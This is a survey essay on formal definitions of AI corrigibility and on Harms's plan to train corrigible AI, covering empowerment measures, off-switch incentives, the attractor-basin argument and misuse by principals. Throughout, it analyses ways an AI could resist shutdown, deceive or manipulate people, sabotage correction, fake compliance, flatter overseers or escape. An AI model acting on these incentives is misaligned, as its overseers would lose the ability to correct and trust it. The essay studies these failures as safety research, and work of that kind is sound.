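Many recent experiments use effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures the information in what the person actually does. This is easier to estimate, but it brings back a problem that Harms avoided by fixing $Q$ in advance. If Alice orders her favourite dish 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two 5 per cent, her effective empowerment is about 0.57 bits, even with perfectly obedient servants. An AI could nearly triple that, to 1.58 bits, by making her so indecisive that she orders at random.

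### Assistants trained to empower people

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Predictable code carries little information about how the program will develop, so they reasoned that the assistant should write that code and leave the real choices to the programmer.

The assistant's training data came from 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution, which was cut off at a random point. A language model estimated how probable the rest of each solution was. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and then to stop. This training didn't require people to rate the assistant's suggestions, or the assistant to infer the programmer's goal.

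In tests where another language model played the programmer, this training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked for 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with the same model without the training, which was limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

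| | Trained to empower | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The trained assistant made fewer and much shorter suggestions, so the study can't show whether people liked being empowered or just being interrupted less. In simulations, the trained assistant beat versions limited to 10 tokens, which is slight evidence that brevity alone doesn't explain its advantage. People's preferences are also an awkward test of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their empowerment in the long run.

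The training also measures how predictable a person is, which isn't the same as how much power they have. In the simulations the threshold was about 80 per cent. If Alice orders pizza nine nights in ten, an assistant trained that way would fill in "pizza" for her. This is harmless while she can reject the suggestion. But Ellis and colleagues also suggest assistants that take predictable actions automatically, and Alice would have to notice such an assistant's mistake in time.

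Other people may lose power when an assistant helps its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander walked towards their own goals, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. One version of the assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and pursued it. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each set of abilities and counted those in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

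| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or built a bottleneck and stood in it. In others the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. An assistant that moves boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander, so part of the disempowerment reported in the table is a failure to help.

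The low figure in the last row may also be partly due to how the researchers estimated empowerment. They assumed that the bystander moves at random, and Yang and colleagues suspect that this removed the assistant's reason to freeze the bystander.

As a preliminary remedy, the researchers had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. The researchers see no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

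### Counting the goals a person can reach

Ram Potham, who restated CAST with Harms, has also worked on a rival approach. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many different goals a person could attain, without asking which goals the person has. If $V(g)$ is the probability that somebody who wanted $g$ would get it, then

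$$X = \sum_{g} V(g)^2, \qquad \text{power} = \log_2 X$$

A person who can choose among $k$ certain outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so Alice again has 1.58 bits with obedient servants. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliability. With servants who are right 70 per cent of the time, she has about 0.56 bits.

The probabilities depend on what people know and how often they make mistakes, which leads to several of Cora's habits. Suppose a person has two buttons and the AI can do task A or task B. If the buttons have no labels, the person presses one at random and has −1 bit of power, even if the AI intends to respond differently to each. If the AI labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a careful person has close to 1 bit. The AI therefore explains what it will do. The commitment has to be binding because, once the person has pressed a button, both tasks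 leave them with the same future power.

The AI also asks for confirmation. In one example, the person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and is slightly impatient. The AI does best by asking twice before it acts, which raises $V$ from 0.90 to about 0.99. If the person is less patient, it asks less often.

This score has nothing like Harms's baseline. To work out how easily Alice could get pizza, the AI imagines her wanting pizza and acting on that wish, so it never scores an order that conflicts with what she is imagined to want. If rubbish counts as a fourth possible goal, obedient servants give Alice 2 bits, and servants who bring everybody rubbish give her zero.

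But this measure gives no more weight to what Alice actually wants than to anything else she might have wanted. If the servants refuse only the order for her favourite dish, her power falls from 2 bits to 1.58. With a thousand possible dishes, it falls by about 0.0014 bits out of 10. Heitzig and Potham also make the AI choose partly at random, favouring better options, because maximising an imperfect measure could be dangerous. With the settings from their experiment, an AI that chose once between full obedience and refusing the favourite dish would pick full obedience only 50.1 per cent of the time.

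The off-switch also does badly, because the AI gives people the least ability to stop it when they depend on it most. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help, and the AI decides whether the person's "pause" and "destroy" buttons work. In most cases it enables only the pause button, because a person who destroyed the AI would lose its help forever. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance at each step that the person would destroy it, the AI enables both buttons only if they could attain about 92 or more goals alone. If they could attain only about one, it disables both.

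It can also be paternalistic. In another example, it will give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the chance that they will take it is below about one in a million, whereas Cora would warn Prince and then do as he said.

The score doesn't forbid deception. For example, two people can each cooperate or hold back. If their beliefs about each other are correct, one is certain to attain their goal and the other has a one in three chance. If the AI convinces each that the other will hold back, both cooperate, and each has a three in four chance. Under this score, the AI prefers to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs, but aren't sure that the behaviour is undesirable.

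Changing somebody's goals carries no penalty either. The AI gains nothing from the new goals themselves, because it already counts every possible goal. But it gains by making people better at acting on whatever they want, so it would still give Alice the drug that makes her decisive and cruel.

The measure handles groups better than a simple sum of powers. It adds up $1/X$ for everybody, and a lower total is better. Reducing a person from two options to one raises their $1/X$ from 1/2 to 1. Nobody who already has two options can gain enough to make up for that, because their own $1/X$ can only fall by less than 1/2. The measure also breaks part of the tie in the case of Prince and Harry, who disagree about making a drug. Obeying only one of them gives a total of 2.5, while either rule that shares control gives 1.6. But the measure still gives Cora no reason to prefer the rule that requires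 both men to agree.

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, on a small grid where a locked door separates a simulated person from the rest of the map. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the method can work on one small map. The paper's results about buttons, pills and deception come from worked examples.

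In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar score from axioms. Under one axiom, making every goal equally slower to reach can't change which of two situations gives a person more power. Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms for one person's power lead to the logarithm of a sum of terms, each raised to the same exponent above 1.

They hope that corrigibility will emerge from this broader objective and won't need separate treatment. Harms instead wants corrigibility to be the only goal. The two-button example seems to support him, since an AI that accepts correction for the sake of people's power has a reason to refuse when correction would reduce that power too much.

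### Power over the AI's own policy

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proposed a measure that covers only a person's power over the AI. This measure, which he calls policy-modification corrigibility, is how much the human's policy can determine the policy that the AI follows later.

Suppose an AI has eight possible policies for next week, one of which is to stay switched off. If its operators can install any of the eight, their choice carries 3 bits. If they can only leave it running or switch it off, their choice carries 1 bit. An AI that obeys every order except orders to modify it can score 99 per cent of the maximum on Harms's formula, but it scores zero on this measure.

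The off-switch is still only one option among many, so an AI that accepts the other seven policies but refuses to be switched off keeps 2.81 of the 3 bits. An AI that always installs the policy listed right after the one the operators chose keeps all 3 bits, because information doesn't depend on what the operators want.

Turner also examined whether an ordinary goal could make an agent accept modification. In his toy problem, the agent ends up in state A, B or C after ten steps, and its reward depends on the final state. At the start it can disable the correction mechanism and then choose any of the three states. Otherwise, people give it a new policy that takes it to A.

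If the reward depends only on the letter, the agent has a reason to disable the mechanism unless A is already its favourite. With three different rewards, A is the favourite in one ranking in three, and with a hundred states it would be the favourite in one in a hundred. In those cases the correction achieves nothing, because the agent would go to A anyway.

People would also like to be able to send the agent to B or C. An agent that accepts all three corrections must find each state at least as good as the other two, so it must value all three equally, which leaves it no reason to prefer any course of action.

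One could make the agent's reward depend on whether people have corrected it. To accept every correction willingly, the agent must then prefer every corrected outcome to every uncorrected one. This works if people are going to correct it by default, but if they would otherwise leave it alone, it has a reason to manipulate them into correcting it. To behave well in both cases, it would have to rank the corrected version of an outcome above the uncorrected version in one environment but not in the other. An agent that maximises expected utility over final states can't do this because it has one fixed ranking.

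The argument doesn't rule out utilities that depend on history, which is the kind Harms wants. Turner also identifies a partial exception, attainable utility preservation. This method penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, then preventing the shutdown greatly changes that ability and incurs a large penalty. The argument doesn't apply to this method because the penalty depends on how the environment works. However, the method protects the off-switch only in a narrow range of cases, and Turner doesn't consider it a solution.

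| Measure | Subtracts a term for values? | Penalises changing values? | Power over what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms's formula | Yes | Yes, through sim | Whatever the Domain contains |
| Empowerment in bits | No | No | The world |
| Effective empowerment | No | No, and it rewards indecision | The world |
| Heitzig and Potham | No | No | The world |
| Turner's measure | No | No | The AI's policy |

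The incentive to ruin the world therefore seems specific to Harms's formula, since no other measure here contains the subtraction that causes it. The weak protection for the off-switch is much more general, because any measure that counts options treats switching the AI off as one option among many, and gaining enough others can outweigh losing it. Harms's measure is also the only one of the five designed to protect people's values, and the difficulties with sim come from that added aim.

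### Definitions that don't rest on power

Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes an existing goal and changes how the AI scores its actions. The AI is given a way to reject any update to its goal without penalty. An action's score is the value it would have had under the original goal if the AI had rejected all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The AI considers only this immediate score.

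Suppose the AI gains 10 points by finishing a task and loses 2 points by unplugging its off-switch. Its operators will stop the task if they can.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10 + bonus |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 8 | 8 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 8 | 8 + bonus |

The AI now does the task, leaves the switch alone and lets its operators stop it. The score doesn't weigh the off-switch against anyone's other options, so the AI can't trade it for them. But developers have to give the AI a working way to refuse updates and rely on the bonus to keep the AI from using it. They also have to make sure interfering with the update signal always has some downside for the AI, because the score doesn't discourage interference that has none.

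Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. A 2026 version of the paper adds tests in which language models wrote code with the transformed goal in their prompt. Hudson reports that these systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when nobody updated them. The transformation covers only updates through approved channels, so if people want the AI to keep them informed or leave their values alone, they have to put that into the original goal.

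*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a broader definition. The AI has five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer.

In the simplest version, the AI can act at once, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. Waiting earns +1 for deference and the other two options earn −1. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round is to wait, leave the switch as it is and say only true things. He extends the result to many rounds, where errors in learning the scores can cause failures, but the probability of failure is limited.

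He also proves that no single reward can meet all of MIRI's desiderata across a certain class of problems. That class allows for an action that replaces the AI's rewards with one more than twice as large as any it could otherwise get, and for disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores as good. So the theorem is mainly a warning against relying on one naive reward in every situation.

Neither definition has a separate term for changes to a person's values, although Nayebi's truthfulness and low-impact scores would rule out some ways of causing them. His definition does use subtraction, but it gives the AI no reward for sabotage. For example, the off-switch score is minus the size of any change in the probability that the switch works, so an AI gains nothing by lowering that probability. Taken literally, though, the score also penalises raising it. The single-round game has no broken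 switches, but in a setting with them, repairing one would lower the AI's score as much as breaking a working one.

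## Pursuing corrigibility without a correct formula

Harms could withdraw the formula and keep the plan because, in 2024, he hadn't meant anybody to train an AI on it. He expected developers to teach corrigibility through carefully chosen examples. His sketch uses ordinary machine learning, since that is what companies have, although he would prefer a method that let people see what they were building:

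1. A model learns how the world works by predicting a large collection of text and video.
2. Developers add examples of a corrigible agent at work, and reward the model for acting as that agent does.
3. They move the model slowly into situations that the examples don't cover, look for the smallest change that makes it behave incorrigibly, and add each failure to its training. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, helps to find failures. The model stays in the laboratory and off the internet.
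4. Once everybody is confident that the model is deeply corrigible, they make it more intelligent in small steps, and stop or go back if anything odd turns up.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Harms added that training should reward what the AI does, not what it claims. If an AI is rewarded for saying "yes" when asked whether it is corrigible, it learns to say "yes". It needs practice with people who actually try to modify it.

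### Why a single goal

The argument for the plan starts from the claim that almost any goal other than corrigibility gives an agent a reason to resist correction. Harms imagines an agent that cares 60 per cent about paperclips and 40 per cent about staples. It may make only paperclips, but it won't delete its interest in staples, because staples might become easier to get. He pictures the space of possible goals as a mostly flat map, on which an agent stays wherever training leaves it.

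A powerful agent needn't seek power. Sleepy-Bot, another of his hypothetical agents, wants only to switch itself off, so even with enormous intelligence it would probably do that and leave the world alone. But it is useless, and an agent with a slightly different goal could be deadly. If it wanted never to be switched on again, it would have a reason to stop anyone who might switch it on.

The same thing can happen when an AI has a second goal alongside corrigibility. Suppose developers train an AI to be equally corrigible and ethical. Training will probably give it only a rough version of ethics, and it may then deceive people to protect that version. Harms doesn't say that this must happen, since it depends on the weights and on the AI's opportunities.

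He also rejects Paul Christiano's hope that an AI which serves people's short-term preferences will be corrigible because people prefer it to be. If such an AI overrates happiness, it would judge that admitting the mistake would make people worse off. So it has a reason not to tell its makers about the mistake, even though that is what they most need to know.

Yudkowsky has argued for supplementing a central principle with particular safeguards, such as a suspend button and conservative planning. Harms thinks this is backwards if the safeguards are extra goals. An AI that values acting locally for its own sake might mislead its principal in order to act more locally. Or suppose a spaceship's captain orders an AI to switch off while it is repairing the life-support system. If the AI values instant shutdown for its own sake, it may stop without warning the captain, and the crew may die. A corrigible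 AI mentions the life support and offers to put it back together first.

Harms wants safeguards outside the AI's goals, including switches that cut the power. These meet Yudkowsky's concern when the system is weak, but help much less when it is strong, because Harms expects a superintelligence to get around them.

### Where useful work comes from

An agent that cares only about correction still has to do something useful. It treats orders as corrections, as with Cora's cat drawings, so its principal can order any kind of work.

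A company could instruct its AI to be helpful, harmless and honest with the public, the three aims the AI company Anthropic has used for its models. The AI would treat members of the public as users, whom it serves only because the company, its principal, told it to. If somebody asked for help setting up a laboratory to develop vaccines against engineered viruses, the AI would refer the request to the company rather than having to decide alone whether the person was a defender or a terrorist.

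One objection is that this checking makes the AI less capable, because much of AI's power comes from its freedom to find unexpected routes to a goal. Harms replies that a corrigible AI can solve a maze by turning left, turning right or building a jetpack, but won't blow up the maze without asking. He concedes, though, that a corrigible AI would probably lose a war against an equally powerful AI that answered to nobody.

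The difference in speed is harder to deal with. Harms compares the principal of a superintelligence to a preschooler in charge of an adult. The adult could spend days explaining a decision that takes minutes to carry out, but if the child insists on a rapid series of high-stakes decisions, disaster seems inevitable. Harms thinks there is perhaps a 25 per cent chance that people will need an AI to work faster than a wise team can check, and a higher chance if many groups have such systems. He hopes that a few slow, well-checked actions will be enough to end the danger. If not, he says, a principal who demands that the AI act too fast to be checked is in a sense at fault, which may be fair but doesn't make anyone safer.

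### The attractor basin

Harms expects the first attempt at training to fall short of true corrigibility. He hopes a near miss can be repaired, because a mostly corrigible agent will mostly let people correct it and will point out some of its own flaws. Christiano had described this as an attractor basin, meaning that an agent that starts close enough to true corrigibility will move towards it. An agent that narrowly missed human values would have no such tendency and would keep its flawed values.

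In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked why a partly corrigible AI wouldn't sabotage attempts to make it more corrigible. Harms agreed that it would have a reason to. An AI that cares 99 per cent about corrigibility and 1 per cent about paperclips could escape and make paperclips, sacrificing its larger concern for corrigibility. Wiblin asked which side wins, and Harms said nobody knows.

An agent that gives 99 per cent of the weight to corrigibility and 1 per cent to making paperclips is less safe than those percentages suggest. If both concerns run from 0 to 1, staying corrigible scores 0.99 and escaping scores 0.01. But if every paperclip adds a fixed amount, with no upper limit, the 1 per cent may outweigh everything else for an agent that expects to convert a whole planet. Calling an agent "nearly corrigible" is therefore reassuring only if its other goals are bounded.

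Some mistakes about the principal's identity are easier to correct than others. If an AI mistakes all other agents for its principal, Harms expects it to obey when humans tell it to shut down. If it thinks its principal is the wiser person Alice would become after long reflection, it may resist the real Alice. Harms guesses that she could eventually change its mind, but he considers mistakes about the principal's identity one of the plan's weaker points.

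Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who used to work at MIRI, persuaded Harms that the picture of the marble leaves out a further problem. The picture places minds close together if they are about equally corrigible. But developers have to change the software, and two minds that are nearly equally corrigible can have almost nothing else in common. Harms gives the extreme case in which some neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but none can reach it. Developers who have a network that comes close are near the bottom of the basin in this picture, but to get any further they must build a different kind of mind.

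Small changes can also have large effects. Training loss may fall smoothly while behaviour changes abruptly, as when a model suddenly becomes able to multiply three-digit numbers. Harms now says that a correction might push the agent out of the basin, and that somebody needs to show from first principles why it wouldn't.

One commenter on his retraction didn't find this decisive. The commenter said that developers who make a big change must take care to land in the basin again, and that small changes might be enough. When someone else asked how developers could tell whether they were in the basin, the commenter suggested overseers who understand corrigibility well and tools for monitoring the AI's reasoning, but admitted that the basin might not be very real. Another reader would replace the marble analogy with evolution, in which the outcome depends on the environment, as when people select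 cats for friendliness.

### When the signs of error disappear

Harms's second concession is that a repair may remove the symptom of a fault without removing the fault. For example, an engineer might stop an engine's grinding noise by taking it apart and putting it back together, without knowing whether the fault is gone. The engineer can find out by running the engine for a year, but the equivalent test for a superintelligence could kill everybody.

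Suppose an AI has 100 flaws, and tests reveal 60 of them. The developers add training examples until the AI passes every test. If this training removes 30 of those 60 flaws and only teaches the AI not to show the other 30, 70 flaws remain and the tests detect none of them.

In 2024 Harms already thought the plan would most likely fail because a company released its AI too early, after weaker models had behaved well. He has since conceded that even a patient company could run out of visible errors long before the AI was secure. With a good theory of minds, developers would know what to look for, as mechanics who understand combustion know to check an engine's exhaust. Harms now expects the signs of error to vanish quickly without such a theory. He still thinks corrigibility allows some room for trial and error, but only for people who have one.

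The commenter who thought small changes might be enough replied that the plan needn't go that far. Corrigible AIs could do useful work up to some limited level of ability, more safely than AIs that flatter their overseers or scheme against them. The commenter guessed, with little confidence, that a serious effort without new techniques would have a 10 to 75 per cent chance of producing a corrigible AI about 5.5 standard deviations above the human average, a level roughly one person in fifty million reaches. Such an AI could at least tell the companies that their methods were bad.

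The commenter would, however, have the AI work on something like biotechnology rather than alignment research, because an AI that studies how reflection can break an AI's values may break its own. Harms says that Yudkowsky has a similar worry about training an AI to dwell on the possibility that it is misaligned. This worry complicates the case for the basin, which relies partly on the AI looking for its own flaws.

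The same commenter worried that training may favour flattery. If overseers misjudge 5 answers in every 100, an AI that always gives the corrigible answer earns the reward 95 times, while one that gives whatever the overseers will like earns it every time. Even this small gap pushes training towards flattery, and a cleverer AI will be better at spotting the overseers' mistakes. The commenter suggested freezing the part of the system that judges outcomes before the AI gets that clever, while letting the rest improve a little longer.

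### The debate with Gillen

Liron Shapira, who hosts the online programme *Doom Debates*, brought Harms and Gillen together to debate the plan, and they agreed on a great deal. Both expect catastrophe if companies rush ahead. Harms puts the probability at 80 to 95 per cent, and Gillen puts it somewhere above 90. Harms would much rather nobody built a superintelligence, even a corrigible one. Both would use external controls whatever the AI's goal. Gillen prefers corrigibility to human values as a target, because success would give people room to make later mistakes, but he thinks the choice makes no difference with present methods.

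Harms and Gillen disagree about whether people can make AI corrigible by finding failures and patching them. Gillen doesn't think this works as engineering without a much deeper understanding of how AI systems work. Harms has accepted much of that criticism, so their remaining disagreement is narrow. He told Shapira that even if every company adopted his plan, his estimate of the danger wouldn't change, because the plan would remove one source of doom but leave the others.

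They also disagree about simplicity. Harms compares training an AI on a list of desired behaviours to building a ship from a list of parts. The builder may forget something that stops the ship capsizing, whereas somebody who understands seaworthiness might get it right first time. Gillen finds it harder to see a simple core in corrigibility, but his main objection applies even if there is one. He argues that many different minds would fit the same training examples, and that training tends to settle on some of them rather than others. Corrigibility therefore has to be simple in the sense that training favours it, which may have little to do with what people find simple.

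Harms answered by comparing corrigibility with other goals. He said that he can at least write sensibly about corrigibility, which he couldn't do for moral philosophy, and that simpler goals, such as making as much diamond as possible, would be fatal. This is a reason to prefer corrigibility to the alternatives, but it doesn't answer Gillen, because how easily a person can explain an idea is little evidence of what a neural network will learn from examples of it.

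Shapira asked why Harms wasn't equally hopeful about what companies already do, since an AI that imperfectly tries to please its users might also suggest ways to please them better. Harms replied that rewarding AIs for pleasing people predictably produces flattery and manipulation. But if the commenter is right about overseers' mistakes, examples of corrigibility could produce them too.

### What experiments could settle

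Some of these questions are open to experiment. In their June 2025 paper, Potham and Harms set out a research programme in four phases.

| Phase | What they would do | What they would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tune models on examples, reward corrigible answers, write constitutions that contain only corrigibility principles | Which methods make corrigibility the only top-level goal |
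| Scaling | Repeat the best methods on models from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters | Whether corrigibility survives further training and long use |
| Instruction | Tell the model how to treat third parties, then give it a conflicting order | Whether it follows the first instruction well and lets the new one override it |
| Safety | Offer it chances to escape, gain an advantage or exploit disagreement among its principals | Hidden resistance, manipulation and faked compliance |

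They would also compare ways for the model to keep track of its principal, such as a long conversation, a written prompt, an external database or changes to the model's parameters.

The paper includes training text with short stories, each labelled as right or wrong behaviour for such an agent. Because existing models associate "corrigibility" with ethics and balancing many people's interests, the text replaces it with an obscure synonym, "anapartistic". An agent is labelled right when it installs a new factory algorithm as ordered, reports that it causes more defects and keeps going. An agent that sets up a camera to photograph strangers without their consent is also labelled right, because the principal ordered it. An agent is labelled wrong when it refuses to cut shipping costs because customers would wait longer, or when it buys the principal's favourite groceries unasked.

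One proposed method, which cites Harms's 2024 work, would reward agents for scoring high on a formal measure of corrigibility. This departs from Harms's preference for examples, and he withdrew his formula five months later. Examples have a practical advantage here because a reader can object to a story about a camera.

Potham and Harms reported no results, and Harms still knew of essentially no experiments when he spoke to Wiblin in October 2025. He had searched the literature when he wrote up the plan and found nothing on the idea as he understands it. He thought a single researcher could make a benchmark by writing stories, asking models what they would do and scoring the answers. He also wanted somebody to explain corrigibility to many people online and see whether they agreed about new cases. If thoughtful people disagreed widely, he would take that as evidence against corrigibility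 being a single concept. He would also worry if an AI's score rose while it began to treat people badly.

Later work, such as Hudson's 2026 experiments with language models, has tested related ideas. But those models had another goal to pursue, and the tests didn't examine whether a nearly corrigible AI helps people make it fully corrigible. To test that, researchers would have to train an AI towards corrigibility alone, stop before it is fully corrigible, and see whether it becomes more or less corrigible as its capabilities grow. Harms suspects that even practice at mathematics makes an AI less corrigible, so mathematics training would be an obvious first test.

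### A bad principal

If all of this worked, the AI would serve an evil principal as readily as a good one. Wiblin raised this concern in the 80,000 Hours interview. Companies now train their models to refuse some requests from anybody, including most of their own staff. If Harms persuaded them that this was a mistake, they might build a superintelligence that follows any order, even an abhorrent one. Harms agreed that people should worry about this, and has written that misuse is probably the approach's greatest flaw.

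Part of his answer is the distinction between principals and users. If a member of the public asks for a bioweapon, the AI refuses because the principal wouldn't want it to help. If the principal asks, the AI warns them and then builds it, just as Cora killed the burglar, so the distinction doesn't protect other people from the principal.

Harms's strategy relies on choosing the principal well. He imagines perhaps five people whom various governments select for wisdom, kindness and stability. The AI would answer to their consensus, not to any one of them, and courts would handle their disputes. They might ask it to identify the main threats to humanity and propose the least invasive remedies, or to write a guide to building an AI with good values. If no such people exist, he says, the strategy is doomed and developers should discard it.

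He considers misuse a colossal problem, but one that is well understood and that people could solve with enough motivation. An AI with subtly wrong values worries him more because nobody knows how to prevent that. That ranking is reasonable if the choice of principal is still open. But whoever builds the AI decides whom it answers to, and a company or government that has just built one would have to hand control to five outsiders.

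Potham and Harms propose certifying principals, auditing them and making them legally liable for what their AI does. They also want technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Limits that are part of the AI's goals are the kind of second goal that Harms warns against, and a principal can order the AI to help remove limits outside its goals, such as a switch that cuts the power.
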